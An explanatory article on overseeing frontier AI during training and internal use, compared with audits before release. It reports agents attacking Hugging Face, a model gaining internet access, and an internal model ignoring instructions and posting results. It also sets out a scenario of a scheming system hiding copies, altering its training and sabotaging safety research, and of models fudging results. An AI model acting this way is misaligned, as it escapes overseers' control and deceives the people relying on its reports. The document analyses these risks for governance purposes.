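# Controls on training and internal use of frontier AI models, compared with audits before release

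## The stages of a model's life and where each kind of oversight applies

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, most formal scrutiny has come shortly before release, when the company and sometimes independent testers check the finished model for dangerous abilities. By then the company's staff may have been using the model for some time. Critics argue that a model able to help build its successors is already dangerous during that earlier period, so rules should cover its training and internal use.

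The cutoff for "frontier" is a convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent scrutiny of AI companies, counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

### From a plan to a released model

A model begins as a plan for how much computing power to use, what data to train on, and which training methods to apply. The plan matters for safety even before the model exists, because it determines how large a jump in ability the company will attempt. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) gives the example of a training experiment that makes a system 1,000 times larger before anyone understands similar systems at smaller scales.

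The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text in a very large body of writing. This produces the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so theft is a risk from this point on. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, a pre-trained model has broad capabilities but no built-in safety protocols, and it may produce harmful text or fail to follow instructions. Normally only the staff working on the training run (one continuous use of computing power to create or improve a model) can use it.

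What the model can reach at this stage is very little, and Sharkey and colleagues have a useful vocabulary for saying so. Their term "affordances" means the resources and openings that a system's surroundings offer it, such as an internet connection. They then separate three things that the word "capability" usually runs together:

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances at all.
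- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities add whatever it could do after using its present affordances to get more. A model that can't add two six-digit numbers, but can browse the web, can find a calculator there.

A model in pre-training on a fixed set of text can only output predictions for the batch of text it is processing. Its contextual and reachable capabilities stay near zero, while its absolute capabilities may grow substantially.

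Reinforcement learning (RL) ends that confinement. In RL a model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it according to a score for the result. The Frontier Model Forum lists RL among the "post-training" methods that turn a pre-trained model into one that follows instructions and refuses some requests. In one common version, people compare two of the model's answers, and their preferences supply the score. For agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, the score can come from practical work such as writing safe software. A model that learns by writing and running software needs a computer to run it on, and somebody has to decide what that computer connects to. Sharkey and colleagues therefore call the usual line between training and deployment an imperfect guide to risk, since a model still in training can already have dangerous affordances.

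OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company trains frontier models without live internet access. The models run in sandboxes (restricted software environments) on virtual machines, in a computing cluster cut off from the internet. OpenAI also tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It rebuilt its systems this way after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Another lapse followed in September, when a research model briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1, as Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

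During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through. A checkpoint can do nothing while in storage, but staff can load it and test it like any other model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-step procedure among its members. They first measure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, they apply safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or for deployment. A test result holds only for the checkpoint tested, because more training can add new abilities.

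The company then starts using the model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The users are employees and sometimes other AI systems. Stix and colleagues point out that the internal version may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers eventually get, and that the company can apply it to its most valuable work, above all AI research. An internal model can also have access to the systems that train other models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its own models, describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the model Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changed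 one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours.

Some models are not released. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of the most advanced systems to stay inside the companies that develop them, possibly for as long as they are in use. OpenAI has already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wanted more time to meet its own safety standards.

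Release, or external deployment, makes the model available to customers or the public. The company can do this gradually, starting with a few trusted testers. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and the company cannot take them back. Release lets many more people direct the model and connects it to many more systems, so its contextual and reachable capabilities can rise suddenly, even though release itself adds nothing to its absolute capabilities.

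In practice, these stages overlap. Employees can use one checkpoint while training continues on another, and developers keep changing a model and the software around it long after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about a system can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Evaluations, audits and upstream controls

An evaluation is a test of a model, such as giving it fifty simulated hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. An audit is an independent judgement on whether a claim is true or whether a company meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They want auditors to have access to training processes, governance records and staff as well as the model.

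Suppose a company claims that its new model won't give customers meaningful help with hacking. An evaluation can measure how often the model helps when a tester asks. To judge the claim, an auditor also needs to know whether the tested model is the one customers will get, whether someone could steal the weights and run them without the safeguards, and whether a manager facing a launch deadline can overrule a bad result.

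Researchers use "evaluation" in different ways. Sharkey and colleagues treat evaluations as one of five kinds of audit, alongside audits of security, deployment, training design and governance. Brundage and colleagues extend the term to measurements of organisations, and reserve "verification" for checking a specific claim, such as the amount of computation a company says it used.

A pre-deployment audit is an assessment of a model and its safeguards, by people independent of its builders, before release. On the line from plan to customer it sits near the end, after training and often after internal deployment has begun. An upstream control is a rule or safeguard that applies during training or internal deployment, before any release decision. OpenAI's ban on live internet access in frontier training is one. Its monitoring of every internal deployment that uses tools is another. The company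 divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances, so it faces one decision when employees want to start using a model and a separate one when customers do. (Brundage and colleagues also use the word "upstream", for the position of AI developers in a supply chain, ahead of the firms that build products on their models. Here it refers to time.)

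A control restricts what a model, or a person using it, can do, while an audit produces a finding that protects people only once someone acts on it. The two can work together, since an auditor can check whether a control exists and works. Audits can also happen at stages other than release. Brundage and colleagues argue that they should cover internal deployment, information security and the way a company makes safety decisions, because a model that never reaches a customer can still cause harm. By their account, however, most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which usually means that they start after release.

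### How testing before release became the norm

The habit of relying on pre-release testing formed in 2023 and 2024. In 2023 METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. METR has since criticised the reliance on pre-release testing. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policy to September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had done so. The United States and the United Kingdom set up institutes to assess AI models in 2023, and countries including Canada, Japan and South Korea followed.

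These policies grew out of worries about misuse, most commonly that a model would help someone make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Assuming that harm requires a user with bad intentions, a model with no outside users can do little damage unless somebody steals it, so the natural safeguards are securing the weights and checking the model before release. Countries treat cars and drugs in roughly the same way, inspecting them before the public can buy them. Release was also a convenient time for a check, since a company has to make a decision then anyway and usually has a near-final model to hand over.

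The elements that METR counted in the twelve policies fit this history:

| Element of the policy | Policies that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

All the policies METR reviewed included deployment safeguards, but a substantial number, eight, also set conditions for halting development, so the early frameworks did cover some of the period before release. Nine set out when or how often to run evaluations, in many cases during training as well as before deployment. Six listed automated AI research among the dangers they covered. OpenAI's framework distinguished between development and deployment. Under it, a model that reaches "High" capability needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before deployment. A model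 that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards against the associated risks during development, whatever the plans for release. However, METR counted only what the policies said. A clause about halting development shows that a company foresaw the problem, but gives outsiders little evidence of whether the company would stop.

Brundage and colleagues report that the British institute (now the AI Security Institute) and its American counterpart (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) found safety issues in unreleased models that the developers then addressed. For dangers that arise from how people use a model, this is how testing before release is meant to work.

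Internal use got much less attention. Stix and colleagues, who reviewed the field in April 2025, wrote that governance of the internal deployment of highly advanced systems "appears absent", although policymakers were already considering external deployment. Some recent documents still focus on external deployment. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It applies OpenAI's risk process to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that result from circumventing oversight. The company keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its wider internal practices.

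### The weak and full forms of recursive self-improvement

A check at release is least suited to the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the process can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, not just a single program that rewrites its own code. Its defining feature is that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes better code and designs as the narrowest route, and adds that AI systems can also improve their successors through data or by dividing labour among many specialised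 agents.

In the weak form of recursive self-improvement, AI speeds up human researchers, who choose the problems and judge the results while models write the code and run the experiments. In the full form, an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic reserves the term for the full form, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet".

Many cases fall between the two, and it is unclear how to classify them. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and soon found that it had to define the term first. In one unclear case, people still do some of the steps and AI only makes the whole process much faster, which Conitzer thinks already happens. In another, AI does everything while people only supply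 hardware and approve each proposed step. A human would formally still be in charge, but Conitzer doubts that this would mean much, and compares the approver to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to overrule a system with more expertise than they have in building AI.

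Some researchers therefore describe self-improvement on a scale. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts the papers by what the system improves (its behaviour in use, its training, the tests used to evaluate it, or the research process itself) and by how far people remain involved. The survey finds that bounded self-refinement, where a system improves within limits and people can measure the gain, is already industrial practice. Where current evidence allows measurement, computing power and other constraints still limit open-ended improvement.

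In a small experiment at home, Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could in its current environment. It did so from a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried a range of them, apparently with some success. The system carried out many of the steps without help, but this was not self-improvement in either form, because the new model was far weaker than the one that built it and did not speed up the next round of research.

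The difference matters because automating AI research could speed it up. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, explains how. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. Companies can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, which would then develop even better AI researchers. The strength of this feedback is disputed, and GovAI itself calls the evidence preliminary.

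Either form can take place entirely inside the company. The company's own researchers, or other AI agents, use the model to produce the plan, code and data for the next training run. Internal deployment then leads back to planning instead of on to release, and the company could develop several generations of models this way before one of them came up for a pre-deployment audit.

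## The argument that the danger begins before release

Testing before sale suits products such as cars and drugs, whose main danger is to the buyer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a short post from January 2025, argues that a powerful AI model is different because a company can endanger outsiders just by possessing it or using it in-house. METR counted its own earlier work among the efforts that had focused on testing before release.

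### Theft, insiders and unintended goals

METR's first worry is theft of the model's weights or of research secrets that would help a thief build a similar model. Checking whether the public version refuses dangerous requests does little to prevent either kind of theft.

In a footnote, METR adds that training is harder to reverse than use. A company can withdraw a model if customers misuse it, or cut off employees' access if they misuse it. Halting a training run keeps the model from becoming more capable, but the company still holds the weights produced so far, and they could be stolen for as long as it stores them without strong security.

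Employees could also misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons. They may have access to a "helpful-only" version, which complies with every request, because researchers often use such versions to measure what a model can do. Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives the examples of an insider who gets a model to hand its weights to a foreign government or to organise a large cyberattack. METR also has a political objection, that the public probably doesn't want a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. If employees use a model for months before release, an audit at release can't prevent misuse during that time.

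Finally, the model could pursue a goal that nobody intended. It might sabotage later AI research, copy its weights off the company's computers, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. METR thinks some of this could happen during training. In January 2025 this risk was the most speculative part of the case. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that agents inside a company can harm outsiders, although it is weaker evidence that a model would sabotage research over a long period.

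METR compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strict security long before anyone deploys them. In Transformer's article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares an internal accident to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who weren't passengers. Both comparisons assume that the model is dangerous. METR therefore demands early security for systems that could automate AI research or build advanced biological weapons.

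Secrecy adds to the problem, because people can't prepare for an ability they don't know exists. METR's example is an image generator without safeguards that can produce a lifelike picture of any scene. People who don't know about it are easier to fool because they have less reason to be suspicious of pictures.

METR calls testing models before release "likely a necessary measure", which can prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime. But it complains that other measures get much less attention. At a minimum, it wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before they let staff use a model widely.

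### Loss of control and hidden power

In April 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published the primer on internal deployment by Stix and colleagues. It describes two scenarios in which a company uses highly advanced systems for AI research without adequate controls.

In one of them, the company loses control. Developers tell a system to improve AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, so they give it harder work, more computers and more independence. It then meets obstacles such as ethics reviews and people who want to change its objective. Getting around them helps with the task, and each success reinforces the habit. The system ends up "scheming", which Stix and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals (ones its developers didn't intend). It might hide copies of itself, alter its own training,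 or sabotage safety research that could expose it. By the time anyone notices, millions of copies might be at work across the company and its partners.

Progress also speeds up in the scenario. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, so that after one year a developer needs only a third of the computation to reach the same performance. They then suppose that an AI researcher raises the yearly gain to ninefold. A year of the old progress would then take six months, since 9^(1/2) = 3. This doubles the speed of progress, although they describe it as tripling. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold gain each year and would cut the time to four months. In either case, the company has a reason to replace each system as soon as a better one is ready, which leaves less time to check it.

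For this scenario to happen, the system has to acquire lasting goals of its own, hide them, and keep hiding them while people give it more access. Stix and colleagues base the first step partly on "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that intermediate goals such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown are useful for many different final goals. For the later steps, they cite experiments in which models schemed, but incompetently and in controlled settings. The scenario is therefore a reason to look for early signs, but it provides no estimate of how likely the outcome is.

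The other scenario could happen even if the AI system is aligned. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system, which does what they ask. They use it to persuade people, plan schemes and build cyberweapons, at first for the company and later for themselves. A traditional coup takes many conspirators, any of whom may refuse or expose the plot, but here AI systems could do most of the work.

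Stix and colleagues think outsiders might not notice. Governments can watch for large purchases of chips and electricity, but a company that advances mainly through better software may not need much more of either. Regulators would be slow to respond, and labour unions would have little leverage over a company with few human workers. An audit before release is a poor defence because the company may never plan a release. Showing that the model reliably follows instructions would not help either, because the conspirators need a model that does.

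Outsiders know little about how companies use unreleased models. Stix and colleagues could find only a few public examples, including GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before release. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but didn't make it public until early 2024, partly because it wanted to study the risks first. Keeping a model internal for a long time can therefore be a sign of caution.

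### The premises about self-improvement

METR's three dangers would exist even if AI contributed nothing to AI research. Recursive self-improvement adds a separate argument about timing:

1. The most consequential use of a model that can do AI research takes place inside the company that built it.
2. In that use, the model shapes the data, code and tests for its successor.
3. A flaw in the model can therefore pass to its successor, perhaps along with a weakened test for that very flaw.
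4. New generations may arrive faster than outsiders can audit them.

If all four hold, an audit before release can come too late even if the auditors make no mistakes, because the model may have passed its flaw on by the time they report.

The first premise is partly an empirical claim and partly a judgement about what counts as consequential. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has, so a system that could replace them might be worth more to the company than anything it could sell. That may be true of a very capable research system, but it is false of a model that is poor at research and has millions of customers, so the argument covers only some models.

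The second premise is empirical and has the best support. Anthropic already attributes most of its new code to its model Claude. There is less public evidence about data and tests, although Transformer reports that internal models increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors.

The third premise claims only that something can happen, and it could happen in several ways. A model can put its own mistakes into the training examples it writes, or leave a case it handles badly out of a safety test. Transformer suggests that a scheming model might also fudge numbers, hide inconvenient results or send researchers after false leads. Such small acts would be hard to catch in research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

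There is little evidence about how often flaws would pass from one model to its successor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors". Misalignment could also shrink if each generation helped researchers find more flaws than it introduced. The argument doesn't depend on compounding, because one serious flaw that nobody notices would be enough. An outside auditor who writes separate tests might still catch that flaw in the successor, which is a good reason to keep auditing finished models.

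According to an article in the National Law Review, human oversight works only if a person has a say while intervention still matters. When AI systems improve themselves, the current system may make the most important decisions about the next one before that person sees a finished model.

The fourth premise is a forecast. Whether it comes true depends on how long an audit takes and how quickly one generation follows another.

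### A six-week audit and a shrinking interval

The table shows how much of the time between generations a six-week audit would use up, counting four weeks to a month.

| Time between generations | Share taken by the audit | Time left before the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 25% | 18 weeks |
| Three months | 50% | 6 weeks |
| Six weeks | 100% | None |

If an audit takes six weeks and a developer finishes a new model every six months, the public could have each audited model for most of the time before its successor appears. But if the developer finishes a new model every six weeks, the successor is ready on the day the auditors report.

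The successor can be well under way sooner than this. In the three-month case, a company finishes model A and, on the same day, invites the auditors in and puts A to work on model B. In the first two weeks A writes much of B's training code and selects its data, and in the third week training begins. At the end of the sixth week the auditors report that A tends to write safety tests that are too easy to pass. The company can keep A from its customers, but B has been in training for four weeks, using code that A wrote and data that A selected, and will face tests that A may have written. The company has to go back through A's work or start again and lose six weeks, and a company racing its competitors will be reluctant to do either.

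That timetable is generous because it assumes the audit starts at once. If the auditors arrive after the company has used A for eight weeks, they report in week 14, two weeks after B is finished. By then the company may be using B to work on model C.

Faster audits would shorten the time in which A can work on B while auditors are still examining A. A two-week audit takes about 8% of a six-month interval between generations and a third of a six-week one. To remove the overlap, the company would have to keep A away from B until the audit ends. A six-week wait would lengthen a six-month cycle by about a quarter and double a six-week one. The wait therefore slows development most when progress is fastest, which is also when there is most reason to want the check. A company could compromise by running a short test before internal use and a longer audit afterwards.

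These numbers are hypothetical and are based on auditors starting from scratch each time. Auditors who stayed inside the company could follow the work as it happened. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have, who would assess training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. He also writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation. He is well placed to see this, but his company benefits if people believe its models are improving quickly.

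### More users and attackers after release

Critics of this argument can reply that most of the danger still comes with release. A released model has far more users than any company has employees, and some of them will try to get around its safeguards. Auditors have limited time, so on this view they should spend it on the risks of public use.

The objection is sound for misuse by customers, as METR grants. But the number of users matters less for the other dangers. A single employee can steal a model's weights, even before release. A handful of executives can concentrate power. An agent with access to the training code can damage a successor even if no customer ever uses the agent.

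Release also brings scrutiny, because customers find faults and the public learns what the model can do. Keeping a model internal avoids the dangers of release, but it also avoids this scrutiny. Stix and colleagues add that companies have good commercial reasons to make a public product safe and reliable, and that these reasons are weaker for internal tools.

In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower progress, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers. But if companies kept using them for research, it would also lengthen the period that worries METR and keep the public uninformed for longer.

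### Whether internal use is small and reversible

A second objection is that internal use is a contained experiment that the company can end at any time. Transformer illustrates this with a hypothetical in which General Motors lets its staff drive souped-up trucks whose engines work only inside a closed arena. The drivers may hurt themselves, but nobody outside is at risk.

There is some evidence for this view. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew a popular internal model that had ignored its instructions and published test results online, although the law didn't require the company to withdraw it. OpenAI improved its safeguards and then started using the model again. One employee thought it was a good sign that the company had accepted a setback to its own research.

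However, the model had reached the public internet before OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI also appears to have waited at least ten weeks to tell the public, so outsiders could not judge whether the response was adequate. And "small" is a poor description of internal use if it means that few people are involved, because a few employees can direct a great many agents.

Reversibility is the more important half of the objection. METR accepted in 2025 that stopping internal use would prevent the risks that come from that use, but this is not fully true if the model has been helping to build another one. Withdrawing the model prevents further contributions, but the code, data and tests it produced remain until someone finds and removes them. Removing them is feasible if the work is recent and the company has recorded which model produced what. It gets much harder once the successor has trained on the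 results and started work on a third model.

### Human review, computing power and experiments

The loop may be too slow to outpace audits. Anthropic describes several things that could slow it. If people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, their review becomes the bottleneck. Experiments need computing power, whose supply depends on chip factories, electricity grids and the connections between chips. People still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust, and models remain worse at this.

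Even with better code, a training run still requires computation, and experiments still take time to produce results. Some accounts of self-improvement leave out these limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' article, for example, predicts that the time needed for innovation will shrink from months to "literally seconds" because AI can keep rewriting its own code.

Anthropic nevertheless expects the acceleration to continue, mainly because AI research rarely depends on a brilliant new idea. Researchers usually make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that kind of work. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, each person can direct more of its work than before, so progress still compounds. Anthropic adds that no capability it can measure has yet stopped following its upward curve. That is weak evidence about the future, because a curve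 that is about to flatten can look the same as one that will keep rising.

Human review is an especially unreliable limit because the company has strong reasons to relax it. Anthropic already has an automated version of Claude review proposed changes to its code. When the company tested this reviewer on past claude.ai incidents, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. That is useful, since human engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would have missed most of them too. A reviewer closely related to the model that wrote the code may also share its blind spots.

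A slow loop weakens only the fourth premise. A flaw can pass from one model to the next whether they are two weeks or two years apart. Slower progress gives auditors more time, but that does little to stop flaws from being passed on if they start only when release is near. The bottlenecks may be more valuable as places to put controls. For example, whoever assigns computing power to a large training run could ask for evidence about the model that helped to prepare it.

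### Whether the companies plan to lose control

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that the companies intend to remove the human limit on the loop. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Piper concludes that people will eventually do little more than read AI-written reports on AI-run experiments and try to check that the agents are still on task, and that there won't be enough human attention to monitor them all.

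She describes a future head of research who is still reading about one generation of models when the report on the next arrives. Hundreds of thousands of agents do the work. According to an AI-written summary that nobody is sure whether to trust, they have done two years of research in two weeks. In her account, the pace picks up each time the company authorises a new model for internal use. A rule that applied only when the company released a model to customers would not cover that decision.

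Piper has strong evidence that the companies want to automate their research, because they say so. She also cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. The increase is striking, but the share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. Her claim that automation means losing control is an inference, and the companies dispute it.

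Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that, if AI became capable enough, each new version of Claude "could be built by the version before it". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic thinks the most likely outcome is that AI keeps speeding up the work while people remain in control of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This suggests that he does not plan to give up control, although he also rejected a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

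In December, the blogger thezvi surveyed the wider debate about letting AIs take charge in *Being Against Handoverism*. The AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak reject the idea. Barak hopes that people can stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping well-behaved systems ahead of badly behaved ones. But he doesn't expect this to work on the industry's current path, and thezvi notes that even Barak's better path needs a cap on the rate of progress, which he doesn't know how to set. In thezvi's view, most companies don't want to hand over control but have no workable plan for keeping it.

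This description seems fairer than Piper's title, but it doesn't refute most of her argument. A company can sincerely want to keep control and still adopt a way of working that leaves nobody time to exercise it. Apollo Research has since asked governments to require companies to report how much of the research loop they have automated, which would show how far they have already moved toward working this way.

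## How much AI already contributes to building AI

Some companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and those figures rose fast in 2026. But the companies choose the definitions and do the counting themselves. Most of the figures measure how much work AI does, which is a poor guide to how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result.

### The share of code

In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code going into its codebase. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. In the November 2 version of the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said that Claude made more than 90% of code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). The average engineer contributed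 over 45 times as much code per day from July to September as in 2024.

If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code, people wrote the other 10%. With output per engineer at 45 times its 2024 level, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as their total output in 2024, which is hard to believe. If engineers write no more by hand than that 2024 total, Claude's share must be at least about 98% (44/45), which is consistent with "more than 90%".

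The volume of code mostly reflects how easily Claude produces it. A model may write a longer program than an engineer would have, or code for an experiment that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run. Anthropic doesn't claim that its models improve 45 times as fast as they did in 2024.

The share of code written by AI is also a limited measure because it can't go above 100%. It has already passed 90%, so it could rise only slightly even if Claude took over the rest of the research.

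### Research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic reported, using a more demanding measure, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* explains that to lead a task, Claude must be able to complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. For example, a researcher might ask which of two training methods works better, and Claude would write the code, run the experiments and report the answer. The researcher would then have to decide whether to believe the result.

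Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is practical because its agents do too much work for people to read it all. But the rating model may share the blind spots of the model it rates, and outsiders can't repeat the ratings because the work is confidential.

The definition could also exaggerate the speed of the change. Suppose Claude does 45% of every task one month and 55% the next. Its contribution has grown by ten percentage points, but the share of tasks it does "most" of has gone from zero to 100%. Real tasks vary, so the jump would be less extreme, but the measure would still rise steeply if many tasks crossed the 50% cutoff at about the same time.

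It is also hard to tell whether 26% overstates or understates Claude's importance. Claude probably contributes a good deal to the tasks it doesn't lead, and the figure leaves that out. But Claude is likely to lead the easier tasks first, and these may contribute less to the next model than the tasks people still lead.

The June account included some evidence about the harder part of research, which is deciding what to do. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps that models and people chose in research sessions. Its best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. This is progress on a skill that people had considered a human advantage. However, picking the next step is easier than deciding which project is worth starting or when to give up on one.

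Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without it. This is closer to a measure of useful output than counting code is, since researchers know which of their work is useful. But they were guessing how much they would have done without the model, and they may have counted work that was worth doing only because the model made it easy.

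### OpenAI's research intern and other claims

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had developed an automated "research intern". According to the Los Angeles Times, the company uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete "well-defined" research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was judging its own system.

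OpenAI defines its milestone by the length and kind of task, while Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work, so comparing the two doesn't tell us which company is further ahead. A system that handles tasks that take several days could do a twentieth of a company's research or half of it, depending on how much of the research comes in well-defined pieces. People also have to define those pieces before the system starts, and turning a vague idea into a precise question is often the difficult part of a research project.

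Statements from two other companies, xAI and Google, are less detailed and include no measurements. Elon Musk said in March that each of xAI's Grok models is built by the one before it, with people "gradually getting less and less in the loop", though not yet out of it. He thought full automation might come by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

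In October, researchers at RAND, an American nonprofit research institution, reviewed the evidence in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, and that several frontier companies report that AI generates most of their new code. But no system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. At the end of November, Amodei similarly wrote that AI can't yet build its successor without people but may be able to soon.

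The weak form of recursive self-improvement is well established, but the full form has not happened, at least in public. Experts disagree about how far apart the two are. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, but that attempts to have models train and improve new systems have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps. He points to Anthropic's charts, which show AI doing more and more of the research. His view depends on that trend continuing through the remaining tasks, which are probably the hardest to automate.

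### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Speeding up one part of a process has a limited effect on the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work gets s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose developing a new model takes 100 days of work, one step after another. Writing code takes 40 days, reviewing it takes 10, running experiments takes 30, and deciding what to try and interpreting the results takes 20. Now suppose AI writes the code 45 times as fast.

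| | Writing code | Reviewing code | Experiments | Decisions | Total | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 days | 10 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Code 45 times as fast | 1 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 61 | 1.6 |
| The same, with three times the review | 1 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 81 | 1.2 |

The company gets its model in 61 days, so it works about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other steps would still take 60 days. If the extra code takes three times as long to review, most of the gain disappears.

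The numbers are invented, but Anthropic has run into the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the company's new constraint, which Anthropic described as a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

The same arithmetic can make the staff poll look more impressive. If AI made people four times as productive at everything except the experiments, their 70 days of work would shrink to 17.5. With the 30 days of experiments, the model would take 47.5 days instead of 100. A fourfold gain for researchers could therefore roughly double the pace of progress, if their answers to the poll were accurate and covered nearly all of their work.

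Amdahl's law limits how much a company can gain by speeding up the steps it already follows, but the company may change those steps and could then gain more. When code takes little effort to write, researchers can test an idea in several small ways before they run a big experiment. A model with good judgement could also save time by suggesting fewer experiments that fail.

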